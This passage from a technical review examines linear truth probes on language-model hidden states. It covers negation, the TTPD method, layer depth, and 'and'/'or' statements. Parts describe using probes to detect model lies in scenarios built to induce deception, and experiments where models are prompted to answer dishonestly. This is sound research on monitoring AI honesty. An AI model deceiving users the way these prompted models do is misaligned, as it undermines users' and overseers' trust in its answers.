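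2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if t_G and t_P are not at right angles. Transfer succeeds if t_G is longer, falls to chance if the two are equally long, and reverses if t_P is longer.

In an invented example where hidden states have just two numbers, t_G is (2, 0) and t_P grows from (0, 1) to (0, 4). In the first row below, the probe direction is (2, 1) and the average true negated statement lies at (2, −1) relative to its dataset's mean, so it scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. For the AUROC, suppose that both numbers also vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

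| t_P | Probe direction | Score of true affirmative | Score of true negated | AUROC on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0.97 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | 20 | −12 | 0.00 |

The AUROC on new affirmative statements is above 0.99 in all three rows and rises as t_P grows. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would therefore rate the third probe best, although it ranks nearly every pair of negated statements backwards.

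The word "not" can also lower accuracy if it shifts the average hidden state. The scores in the table are measured from each dataset's own mean, but a probe in use applies one cut-off to all statements, so such a shift can put every negated statement on the same side. This doesn't change the AUROC, but Levinstein and Herrmann reported accuracy, so their 37% could reflect both reversed ranking and a misplaced cut-off.

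### A classifier that allows for polarity

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on their account and called it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It works in six steps:

1. Record the hidden states of labelled affirmative and negated statements at one layer. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues used layer 12.
2. Subtract the mean state.
3. Use least squares to find the t_G and t_P that fit the formula best.
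4. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, ignoring truth. Its weights give a third direction, for polarity itself.
5. Reduce each statement to two numbers, the dot products of its hidden state with t_G and with the polarity direction.
6. Train a second logistic regression on those two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

Step 3 needs no search. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is

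t_G = (TA − FA + TN − FN) / 4 and t_P = (TA − FA − TN + FN) / 4,

where TA is the mean state of true affirmative statements, FN that of false negated ones, and so on.

The classifier does not use t_P after that. A positive weight on t_P would raise the scores of true affirmative statements but lower those of true negated ones. The polarity score lets the last step set different cut-offs along t_G for affirmative and negated statements. The method therefore depends on a statement having a clear polarity, and a compound statement with "not" in only one clause does not have one. The first future improvement Bürger lists is a more robust way to estimate whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

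In their published abstract, Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy both in distinguishing true from false factual statements and in detecting lies in realistic situations. The lies came from 52 scenarios, written by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which preliminary context leads the model to answer falsely or honestly. Bürger sorted LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies into lies and honest answers by hand. The team's conference slides give the accuracy for these scenarios as 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

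In an earlier summary of the work, TTPD scored 95% on the scenarios, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. TTPD's lead over logistic regression is large given that it was trained only on short, simple statements, which look quite different from the scenarios. TTPD may do better because its last step uses just two numbers per statement, which leaves less room to fit quirks of the training data. However, the result for lies differed between versions of the work. In the abstract on Bürger and colleagues' poster page, the figures are 95% for simple statements but only 82% for real-world lies.

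Later work has reproduced the direction but not always the ranking of methods. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fitted t_G to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and obtained an AUROC of 0.98 on statements the model processed while instructed to deceive. It used t_G rather than logistic regression because the regression's most heavily weighted features changed with the strength of the penalty on large weights, a setting t_G does not have.

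Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on eight Qwen 3, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. To check whether the models' denials of being sentient were truthful, they trained classifiers on affirmative and negated questions with known answers, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?" Logistic regression was substantially more accurate than TTPD on held-out questions. These were of the same kind as the training questions, which favours a method that can use every number in the hidden state. Bürger and colleagues found TTPD's advantage on unfamiliar material, so the two results are compatible. The better choice of method probably depends on how much the test differs from the training data.

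### The balance shifts with depth

Bürger and colleagues' main experiments on each model used a single layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about the locations of cities, and found that the balance between the two changes a great deal as the model processes a sentence. They measured what fraction of the truth-related variance in the hidden states lies along each direction:

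| Layer | Along t_P | Along t_G | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | reversed, AUROC near 0 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | in transition |
| middle layers onwards | declining | dominant | works well |

These figures fit the formula fairly well. Variance grows with the square of length, so the shares at layer 7 imply that t_P is about twice as long as t_G (the square root of 3.8 is 1.95). The last row of the invented example has the same proportions, and the AUROC there is also close to 0. The actual reversal runs from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 12, where the two shares are equal, the formula predicts that a probe will perform near chance, so small differences between topics or datasets could push the result above or below chance.

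The two directions leave about half of the truth-related variance unexplained at layer 7 and a third at layer 12, so the two-direction formula is a simplification even for one topic in one model.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early-layer probes mainly capture surface features such as sentence polarity, and that the model has not yet computed truth at that depth. But t_P is not a detector for the word "not". Sorting statements by whether Paris belongs with France takes factual knowledge, and early layers already supply it. What they seem to lack is the step that combines this match with the negation. In the notation above, that step is a multiplication, because p² = 1 and so

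τ = (τ·p) × p.

A linear probe cannot multiply two signals, so if t_G grows in the middle layers, the network itself has multiplied them by then. This interpretation goes slightly beyond what Poulis and colleagues claim, but it explains the order in which the two signals appear.

It also changes how to interpret the near-perfect scores that probes reach by the early to middle layers when they are trained and tested on negated statements. Every statement in such a test has p = −1, so a probe can be right by detecting whether the city and country match and giving the opposite answer. To show whether the model has taken "not" into account, a test must mix affirmative and negated statements, or train a probe on one kind and test it on the other.

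Poulis and colleagues describe the plane found by Bürger and colleagues as a transitional stage rather than a universal property of truth directions. Evidence from layer 12 supports this view, because the two signals are equally strong there and Bürger and colleagues used the same layer in a closely related model. Probes for simple city statements also support it. Their directions vary in the early layers, change sharply in the middle layers, and are similar in the late layers, which suggests that the model may be converging on one stable direction.

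Putting text before the statement has a similar effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without such text across four models and four datasets. The directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. The study did not vary negation in the same way, but its result is another reason to distrust conclusions drawn from one early layer.

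Depth cannot fully explain the problem, though. Levinstein and Herrmann probed LLaMA-30B at layers 52, 56 and 60 out of 60, and their probes still failed on negations. They used the state at the last word rather than at the full stop, but their initial tests had shown little difference between the two. If t_G became dominant in the later layers of every model, those probes should have done better. Either that older model never developed a dominant t_G, or something else about its last layers interfered with the probes.

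### Larger and newer models handle negation better

Bao and colleagues suspected that the model caused the failure in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, so they tested different models. Their statements covered six topics, namely animals, cities, chemical symbols, general facts, inventors and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, so training and testing involved the same knowledge. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5.

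| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that the inconsistency is in the language model, and that simple probes are good enough once a model represents truth consistently.

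The models in the table differ in more than size. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, but transfer succeeded on four topics instead of none. Bao and colleagues therefore refer to general capability, which they took from standard benchmarks. In a comment under *how well do truth probes generalise*, Sam Marks reports a cleaner comparison within one family, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, where probes also generalised better in the larger models. The comment also extends Marks and Tegmark's idea about size to depth, suggesting that more abstract features may develop through the layers of a single model, so a small model at its middle layers may resemble a large model at an earlier stage.

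An AUROC of 0.5 is a very low threshold for success. In the invented example, a t_P of (0, 1.9) is 95% as long as t_G and gives an AUROC of 0.58 on negated statements, so it would count as a success although the probe would be nearly useless. Topics with AUROCs of 0.45 and 0 both count as failures, but they have different causes. An AUROC of 0.45 suggests that the two signals are about equally strong or that there is little signal at all, while an AUROC of 0 means that t_P is clearly stronger than t_G.

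The choice of layer is a more serious problem for the comparison. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13. According to Poulis and colleagues, t_P and t_G are equally strong at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned model, and probes transfer well to negated city statements a few layers later. The instruction-tuned model's four successes out of six may therefore understate what it represents in later layers. Bao and colleagues chose their layers by the separation ratio, which ignores sign, so it can favour a layer where true and false statements separate clearly in both the affirmative and negated sets but in opposite directions.

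Bao and colleagues probed the 70-billion-parameter models at layer 33 of 80, which is 41% of the model's depth, compared with 38% for layer 12 of 32 in the smaller model. The difference is small, but it could matter because the balance between the two signals is changing quickly at that point in the smaller model. Comparing the best transfer at any layer would show how much of the trend in the table is due to the models and how much to the choice of layer.

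So Bao and colleagues are partly right that the failure lies in the model, because the length of t_P relative to t_G depends on the model and the layer, not on the probe. But a model in which t_P is longer may still have a usable t_G, and a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements can find it. Levinstein and Herrmann's training data made it almost impossible for their probes to find t_G.

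### Is t_G itself a mixture?

A reader of the LessWrong summary by Bürger and colleagues objected that if a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes up two signals, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements might mix up others. The reader suggested that the direction t_G might be a sum of more specific features, such as one that combines truth with the language of the sentence, rather than a basic feature that the model uses.

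The algebra is the same as before. Let ℓ be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose that the truth-related part of the hidden state is really

τ·u + τ·ℓ·v.

In English-only training data, ℓ is always +1, so TTPD would find u + v and treat it as one general direction. In French, where ℓ is −1, the direction separating true from false would be u − v. If v were longer than u, the classifier would rank false French statements above true ones, for the same reason that probes trained on affirmative statements rank negated ones backwards. The same could happen with any other property that never varied in the training data.

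Bürger replied that this possibility could not be ruled out, because nobody can test every change in the data. But t_G was learned from simple sentences on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked on new topics, new types of statement, the realistic lying scenarios and sentences ending in other marks such as "!". Bürger considered the lying scenarios the strongest evidence against the possibility, called for many more such tests, and was unsure whether elementary features exist at all.

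This defence is reasonable, but it covers only the changes that people have tested. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) tested changes in conversational format and found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly elsewhere. A direction that still works when the topic and punctuation change can evidently depend on the format of the text.

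Statements that a model has no basis for judging raise a different difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added claims about invented places to their datasets, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", along with negated versions. Neither version is true or false, so the formula has no value of τ for them. This difficulty does not appear when the data contain only true and false statements, because the averages of any two groups are equally far from their midpoint, and labels of +1 and −1 always fit. In tests on 16 open models, they found that true and false were not encoded symmetrically, and that the models had a third signal for claims that are neither.

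Probes like CCS assume that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. If a model has no support for either, such a probe can at best give both 0.5. It would also give 0.5 if it could not read the hidden states, so its output can't distinguish the two cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore train separate probes for true, false and neither.

The intervention experiments by Marks and Tegmark offer some evidence that models use t_G when they answer. In the two-signal account, their direction from city statements alone is t_G + t_P, and their direction from city statements and their negations is t_G. The second direction had the stronger effect on the models' answers about Spanish words in all four comparisons. The statements about Spanish words were all affirmative, so t_P also separated the true ones from the false ones, and removing it could have weakened the effect. The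 effect was stronger without t_P, which suggests that the models' answers depend more on t_G than on t_P.

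## How well does truth separate when clauses are joined by "and" or "or"?

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated clauses can handle "not". To classify a compound statement, it must also handle two clauses that may differ in truth and a word that determines how their truth combines. Such probes usually do well on "and" and less well on "or". Models show the same gap when researchers ask them directly whether a statement is true, and in some models the gap is very large.

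### How researchers built the compound statements

Most of the results below come from datasets that Bürger and colleagues designed and other groups reused. Long and colleagues report in an appendix that the datasets have 500 conjunctions and 500 disjunctions for each of the six topics from the negation experiments.

The conjunctions join two separate claims about the same topic, for instance that Al Ain is in the United Arab Emirates and that Jilin is in China. Each claim is true with probability p, independently of the other, so the conjunction is true with probability p². Half of the conjunctions should be true, and setting p² = 1/2 gives

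p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Disjunctions can be balanced the same way. A disjunction is false only if both clauses are false, so for half of them to be false, each clause has to be false with probability 1/√2 and true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Bürger and colleagues made disjunctions only for general facts. One example is that either the Earth is the third planet from the sun or the Milky Way is a linear galaxy.

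For the other five topics, both clauses are about the same subject, as in "the Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat' or that it means 'seven'". Half of these "or" statements contain the right answer and a wrong one, in random order, and the other half contain two wrong answers. For example, one false statement is that Korla, which is in China, is in either Azerbaijan or Russia.

The three designs produce different mixtures of true and false clauses:

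| True clauses | Conjunctions | Disjunctions about one subject | Disjunctions of independent clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Only the first | 20.7% | 25% | 20.7% |
| Only the second | 20.7% | 25% | 20.7% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 50% | 50% |

The one-subject disjunctions never have two true clauses, so they have the same truth value whether "either … or" means "at least one" or "exactly one". In the facts dataset, the choice between these meanings affects 8.6% of all statements and about one in six of the true ones.

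Marks and Tegmark earlier built datasets of 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions, all about cities. Their disjunctions join independent clauses, each true with probability 0.29, so they resemble Bürger's facts disjunctions more than his city disjunctions. Bao and colleagues used Bürger's datasets but replaced the pronoun in the second clause of the disjunctions with the full subject, to match the conjunctions.

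The proportions in the table also affect what counts as a good score. A probe that detected only whether the second clause is true would classify 79% of conjunctions correctly, because it would be wrong only when the second clause alone is true. It would also be right on 75% of one-subject disjunctions. Such a probe is conceivable because the second clause comes right before the full stop, where most researchers read the hidden state. Its AUROCs would be 0.79 and 0.75, far above the 0.5 that Bao and colleagues require for success.

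A probe that counted true clauses would do even better. True conjunctions have two true clauses and false ones have at most one, while true disjunctions have at least one and false ones have none. Within each form, the count therefore ranks every true statement above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1 without using the connecting word. A stricter test would rank conjunctions and disjunctions together, because a statement with exactly one true clause is false with "and" but true with "or".

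### Probes trained on single clauses

In recent models, probes trained on affirmative statements also work well on statements joined by "and". Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it worked well on Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions. It also worked on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which amount to conjunctions because both cities have to be in France. Its performance dropped sharply when the list had five cities and the model had to count.

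Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on even more distant data, equations with one operation such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested it on city statements. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 across affirmative statements, negated statements and conjunctions. Its AUROC on conjunctions alone must have been at least 0.88, the value if it ranked the other two kinds perfectly. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. The study did not include disjunctions.

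Conjunctions seem to need more processing than single clauses. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states from successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B and found that true and false conjunctions formed separate groups in later layers than simpler statements did.

Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated clauses from all six topics, using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. They then tested the probes on affirmative clauses joined by "and" or "or". The training data covered the facts in the test statements, so a low score would probably be due to the compound form rather than unfamiliar facts.

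Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both conjunctions and disjunctions for every topic, but the probes did notably better on conjunctions when the topic was animals, chemical symbols or Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that the truth of disjunctions may be harder for this model to interpret.

The three topics with a notable gap all use one-subject disjunctions, but so do cities and inventors, where Bao and colleagues report no such gap, so the one-subject design cannot fully explain it. The pronoun "it" cannot explain the gap either, because they had removed that word. The same three topics also have the fewest clauses, from 164 about animals to 354 about Spanish words, which left less training data on them. However, conjunctions drawn from the same small collections did better.

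Bao and colleagues found that among eight Llama models, probes transferred better to both forms in the more capable ones, as they had for negation. Their probes for Mistral-7B-v0.1, from another developer, also beat chance on both forms, but a probe that ignored one clause would easily do so too. Bao and colleagues chose their layers by a separation ratio that pooled all four logical forms within each topic, so the ratio shows which layer separates true from false best overall, but not whether disjunctions separate less clearly than conjunctions.

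In a comment under *how well do truth probes generalise*, Samuel Marks wrote that the city disjunctions had never worked well with the other datasets in transfer tests on older models, for reasons Marks did not really understand. The remark is informal and includes no figures, but it concerns disjunctions of independent clauses, whereas Bao and colleagues found their clearest gaps in one-subject disjunctions. Weak transfer to "or" is therefore not specific to either design.

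Bürger and colleagues are more positive about how well t_G works on new types of statement, but they judge those types as a group, so t_G could still work better on "and" statements than on "or" statements, or the reverse.

### What the models themselves answer

The 53% that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored on disjunctions comes from a comparison in which Long and colleagues asked seven models for "True" or "False" answers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

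| Model | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 91 | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 96 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 94 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 90 | 90 | 55 |

Every model did worse on "or" than on "and". The difference ranges from about 5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B.

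Having two clauses to get wrong instead of one explains very little of the gap. If Llama-3.1-8B classified each clause with the 97% accuracy it has on affirmative statements, made independent errors, and combined the two results correctly, it would be right on about 96% of both the conjunctions and the one-subject disjunctions. Its actual accuracy is close to that on the conjunctions but more than 40 points lower on the disjunctions.

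Within each family, the larger model did better on "or", by 37 points for Llama, 18 for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. Across families, though, larger models did not always do better. Mistral-7B beat every other model except Llama-3.1-70B, including a Qwen model with twice as many parameters. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the seven, beat Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models. Differences in training, or in how the models respond to this particular prompt, evidently matter too.

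The published table probably contains some copying errors. On the collection of claims written by GPT-3, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B have identical scores to two decimal places under two different prompts. Qwen2.5-7B has the same score on that collection as on conjunctions. The disjunction scores have no such repeats, and the gaps are too large for a small error to matter.

A model could score about 75% by judging one clause and ignoring the other. Four of the models scored well below that, so they were not merely ignoring a clause. The three that scored close to 50% may have given nearly the same answer to every disjunction, or treated "or" as "and", which would make all of the one-subject disjunctions false. With 3,000 disjunctions, chance can shift a score by about one percentage point either way, so Llama-3.1-8B's 53% is probably slightly better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B's 51%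 may not be.

Long and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts. One told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, and the other told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. For disjunctions, the percentages of answers that matched the facts were:

| Model | Neutral | Told to be honest | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 52 | 54 |
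| Llama-3.1-70B | 90 | 91 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 | 56 | 49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81 | 84 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 53 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 | 58 | 48 |

Asking models to be honest made little difference in most cases, but it lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 7 points on "or" statements and by 18 points on "and" statements, the latter from 78% to 61%.

The deceptive prompt is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B reversed most of its answers on affirmative statements, negated statements (32% correct) and conjunctions (25%), but its score on disjunctions stayed at 54%. Its answers to disjunctions were therefore almost unrelated to the facts under all three prompts. Gemma-2-9B's score on disjunctions fell from 81% to 33%, so it must have had much of the relevant information when it answered wrongly. The test is less informative about Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly did not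 follow the instruction to deceive and still answered 79% of affirmative statements correctly.

Models in this experiment may have given the same answer to every statement. When Long and colleagues told Gemma-2-2B to deceive, it scored 50.00% on number comparisons, 49.99% on CounterFact and 50.09% on the claims written by GPT-3. All three datasets are balanced, so a model that always said "True" or always said "False" would get almost exactly these scores. Llama-3.1-8B may have done much the same with disjunctions. Counting how often it gave each answer would show whether it did.

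### Hidden states just before the answer

Long and colleagues trained two probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe was an ordinary logistic regression, and the other used the direction t_G from the TTPD method. They trained both probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on 14 datasets of kinds absent from the training data: six of conjunctions, six of disjunctions, CounterFact and the GPT-3 collection.

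These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the neutral prompt:

| Layer | t_G probe | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 53% |
| 12 | 70% | 62% |
| 13 | 80% | 63% |
| 14 | 82% | 72% |
| 16 | 86% | 75% |
| 21 | 83% | 76% |
| 32 | 84% | 72% |

On simple statements, accuracy peaked around layer 14. On the unfamiliar datasets, the t_G probe peaked two layers later, and Long and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to process "and" and "or". Bao and colleagues counted layers from zero, so their layer 12 probably corresponds to layer 13 here, where both probes were still well below their peak accuracy. The comparison is only approximate because Bao and colleagues used the base model and no instructions, but their transfer results might have been better a few layers later.

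The t_G probe was also about 11 points more accurate than logistic regression at layer 16. Logistic regression's accuracy varied by about 4 points between training runs, compared with 0.1 for the t_G probe. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' finding that their method's advantage appears on unfamiliar material.

Long and colleagues conclude that a truth direction learned from simple statements generalises to logical forms. Their accuracies appear to be averages over all 14 datasets, however, so good results on "and" could conceal poor ones on "or". The average does put a lower limit on the results for "or". Let C be the average accuracy on the six sets of conjunctions, D the average on the six sets of disjunctions, and O the average on the two remaining datasets. If every dataset counts equally, then at layer 16

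(6C + 6D + 2O) / 14 = 85.62%.

D is smallest when C and O are both 100%, which gives

D = (14 × 85.62% − 8 × 100%) / 6 ≈ 66.4%.

So the t_G probe must have classified at least 66% of the disjunctions correctly, compared with 53% for the model's own answers. The true figure is probably higher, because the probe is unlikely to have scored perfectly on CounterFact and the GPT-3 claims, where the model itself answered only about 75% correctly. If the probe was only as accurate as the model's answers on conjunctions and those two datasets, its accuracy on disjunctions would have been about 81%. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives a minimum of 41%, which is below chance and therefore uninformative.

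The first of this calculation's two assumptions is that Long and colleagues weighted the datasets equally in the average. CounterFact contains about three quarters of all the statements, so if they pooled the statements instead, we could infer almost nothing about "or" from the average.

The second assumption is that the probes' labels match the facts. Long and colleagues describe the labels as the model's "instructed" output, which could mean either the answer the model gave or the answer it was told to give. One of their captions supports the second reading, because it describes the label under the deceptive prompt as the flipped one the model was told to output. On that reading, the labels under the neutral prompt are the correct answers. But if the labels were the model's actual answers, the accuracies would show how well a probe predicts what the model is about to say, and the 66% minimum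 would not apply to truth.

The t_G probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was most accurate at layer 26, where it averaged 86.14%. That average implies at least 68% accuracy on disjunctions. If the probe also matched the model's own answers on everything else, its accuracy on disjunctions would have been about 80%, almost the same as Gemma's own. On these assumptions, a probe could separate true from false disjunctions about equally well in both models, even though Llama's own answers were right 53% of the time and Gemma's 81%.

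## Why might "or" be harder than "and"?

Logic alone gives no reason for "or" to be harder than "and". Swapping true and false throughout the truth table for "and" produces the truth table for "or". The datasets of independent clauses have the same symmetry. A process that handles true and false clauses alike should therefore do equally well on "and" and "or" statements.

So a gap between "and" and "or" must come from an asymmetry between truth and falsehood, from how people use the two words, or from the design of the one-subject disjunctions, half of which have one true clause and half of which have none. At least six explanations are possible, and they predict different errors. The predicted scores below are illustrative calculations, not published results. They are based on the proportions of true and false clauses in the datasets and assume that the model judges each individual clause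 correctly.

### Accepting a statement only if every clause is true

A model might answer "True" only when it finds nothing false in a statement. This rule is right for single clauses and "and" statements, but wrong for "or" statements.

| Statements | What the strict rule does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | accepts exactly the true ones | 100% |
| One-subject disjunctions | rejects all of them, because each contains a false clause | 50% |
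| Independent disjunctions | accepts only the 8.6% with two true clauses | 50% + 8.6% = 58.6% |

Five of the six topics use one-subject disjunctions, so the average over all six is

(5 × 50% + 58.6%) / 6 = 51.4%.

With the neutral prompt, the three lowest scores that Long and colleagues reported for disjunctions were 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. The first is a close match, but always answering "True" would give 50%, and the difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. A model that always answers "True" accepts false disjunctions, whereas the other kind of model rejects true ones, but Long and colleagues published only the overall accuracy, which doesn't separate these errors.

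Another of their results counts slightly against the strict rule in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model followed that rule and then reversed its answers when told to deceive, its score should fall from 51.4% to 48.6%. It scored 53.7% under the deceptive prompt, although it reversed most of its answers to conjunctions.

Models show a similar strictness with plural claims. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, gave seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters short scenarios, such as a card with five hearts of which three are red. The models had to say whether "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" were true, false or neither. Adults often consider both sentences neither completely true nor completely false. Four of the seven models most often called both false. When the models gave reasons, they restated the first sentence as a claim that all the hearts were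 red and the second as a claim that none were.

However, the same models were right at least 99% of the time about "Not all the hearts were red", which is true if even one heart is another colour. They can evidently accept a claim because of one case when the wording is explicit and the prompt supplies the facts. Strictness about plurals also doesn't correspond to low scores on "or". Mistral-7B called both plural sentences false in 63% of scenarios, more often than any other model, yet it answered 82% of disjunctions correctly in the experiment by Long and colleagues.

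Llama-3.1-8B made errors on another test that do not look like strictness. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), each answer option joins two statements, and the model has to pick the option that is plausible as a whole. On "and" questions, the model tended to pick a pair with one very plausible statement and one implausible one, which a strict rule would exclude. On "or" questions, it sometimes picked two implausible statements that fit the question's theme, such as "melts into liquid OR burns without oxygen" for a question about combustibility. Choosing among options is a different task from judging one statement, so the model could still be strict when it has to answer "True" or "False".

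### Relying on the last clause

The hidden state at the full stop might mainly reflect whether the second clause is true. In the extreme case, a probe would give a statement a score of 1 if its second clause is true and 0 if it is false. AUROC counts a tie between a true and a false statement as half a success, so the predictions are as follows:

- **Conjunctions:** Every true statement scores 1. Of the false ones, 41.4% have a true second clause and also score 1. The true statement wins 58.6% of pairs and ties in the rest, so the AUROC is 0.586 + 0.414 / 2 = 0.79.
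- **One-subject disjunctions:** Every false statement scores 0. Half of the true ones score 1 and half score 0, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 / 2 = 0.75.
- **Independent disjunctions:** Every false statement scores 0, and 58.6% of the true ones score 1. The AUROC is 0.586 + 0.414 / 2 = 0.79, the same as for "and".

This explanation predicts a difference of at most four points, and none for independent clauses. It also predicts too low a score for "and". The arithmetic-trained probe that Poulis and colleagues tested on city statements must have had an AUROC of at least 0.88 on conjunctions, and probes trained on conjunctions were almost perfect, so the state at the full stop clearly carries information about both clauses.

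A milder version, in which the second clause merely counts for more, is still possible. It predicts that "Paris is in Spain or in France" will look truer than "Paris is in France or in Spain". *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that when a sentence repeats a disjunct, the order of the later alternatives strongly affects how models continue it. The study traced this to attention heads that copy earlier text by matching surface patterns. It didn't test whether models treat the sentences as true, so it makes order effects on truth plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

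### Averaging the clauses

The hidden state at the full stop might instead average the two clauses. If each true clause contributes +1 and each false clause −1, a statement scores +1 when both clauses are true, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is.

A probe trained on single clauses has seen only scores of +1 and −1, so its cut-off lies at 0. Every true one-subject disjunction falls exactly there, halfway between a fully true statement and a fully false one. But 83% of the false conjunctions also fall there, because they have one true clause, so "and" should suffer nearly as much as "or". The outcome depends on small shifts in the cut-off:

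| Cut-off | "And" | One-subject "or" | Independent "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly above 0 | 100% | 50% | 58.6% |
| Exactly 0, ties split at random | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Slightly below 0 | 58.6% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is identical to the strict rule. A model that averages the clauses and leans slightly towards "False" could therefore classify "or" statements as if "or" meant "and". Averaging also predicts that any shift of the cut-off that improves results on "or" will worsen them on "and".

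Averaging could produce a large gap in accuracy between conjunctions and disjunctions but hardly any gap in AUROC, because AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on a cut-off. Adding random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to these scores gives an AUROC of 0.998 for single clauses, 0.93 for conjunctions and independent disjunctions, and 0.92 for one-subject disjunctions.

In its pure form, this explanation leaves out the connecting word, and the results of Long and colleagues count against that. A probe that uses only the truth of the clauses, with one cut-off for all statements, must give the same verdict on "one true, one false" whether the word between them is "and" or "or". It does best by accepting all such statements. It then gets 58.6% of conjunctions and 100% of disjunctions right, an average of 79.3%. The t_G probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85.62% at layer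 16 over six sets of conjunctions, six sets of disjunctions and two other datasets. Even if it was perfect on those other two, its average on the compound statements was at least

(14 × 85.62% − 2 × 100%) / 12 = 83.2%.

This is above the maximum for a probe that ignores the connecting word, assuming the probe used a single cut-off, the 14 datasets counted equally, and the labels matched the facts. If these assumptions hold, the hidden state must also reflect whether the word was "and" or "or".

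A linear probe could use that information, for example, by counting the true clauses, adding 1 if the word is "or", and classifying the statement as true if the total is above 1.5. True conjunctions score 2 and true disjunctions score 2 or 3, while false statements score at most 1. Addition is enough here, whereas negation required multiplying two signals, which a linear probe cannot do. However, a probe trained only on single clauses has no examples from which to learn how much to add for "or".

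### Reading "either … or" as exclusive

A model might interpret "either … or" in these datasets as "one or the other, but not both". It would then treat "or" statements with two true clauses as false, although the datasets label them true.

This cannot matter in the one-subject disjunctions, where at most one clause is ever true. It affects only 8.6% of the independent ones, or about 17% of the true cases, so an exclusive reader would score 91.4% on that dataset and

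(5 × 100% + 91.4%) / 6 = 98.6%

over the six topics. Exclusive readings therefore cannot explain scores close to 50%. At most, they could account for a small loss on datasets that consist entirely of independent disjunctions, such as the city statements by Marks and Tegmark.

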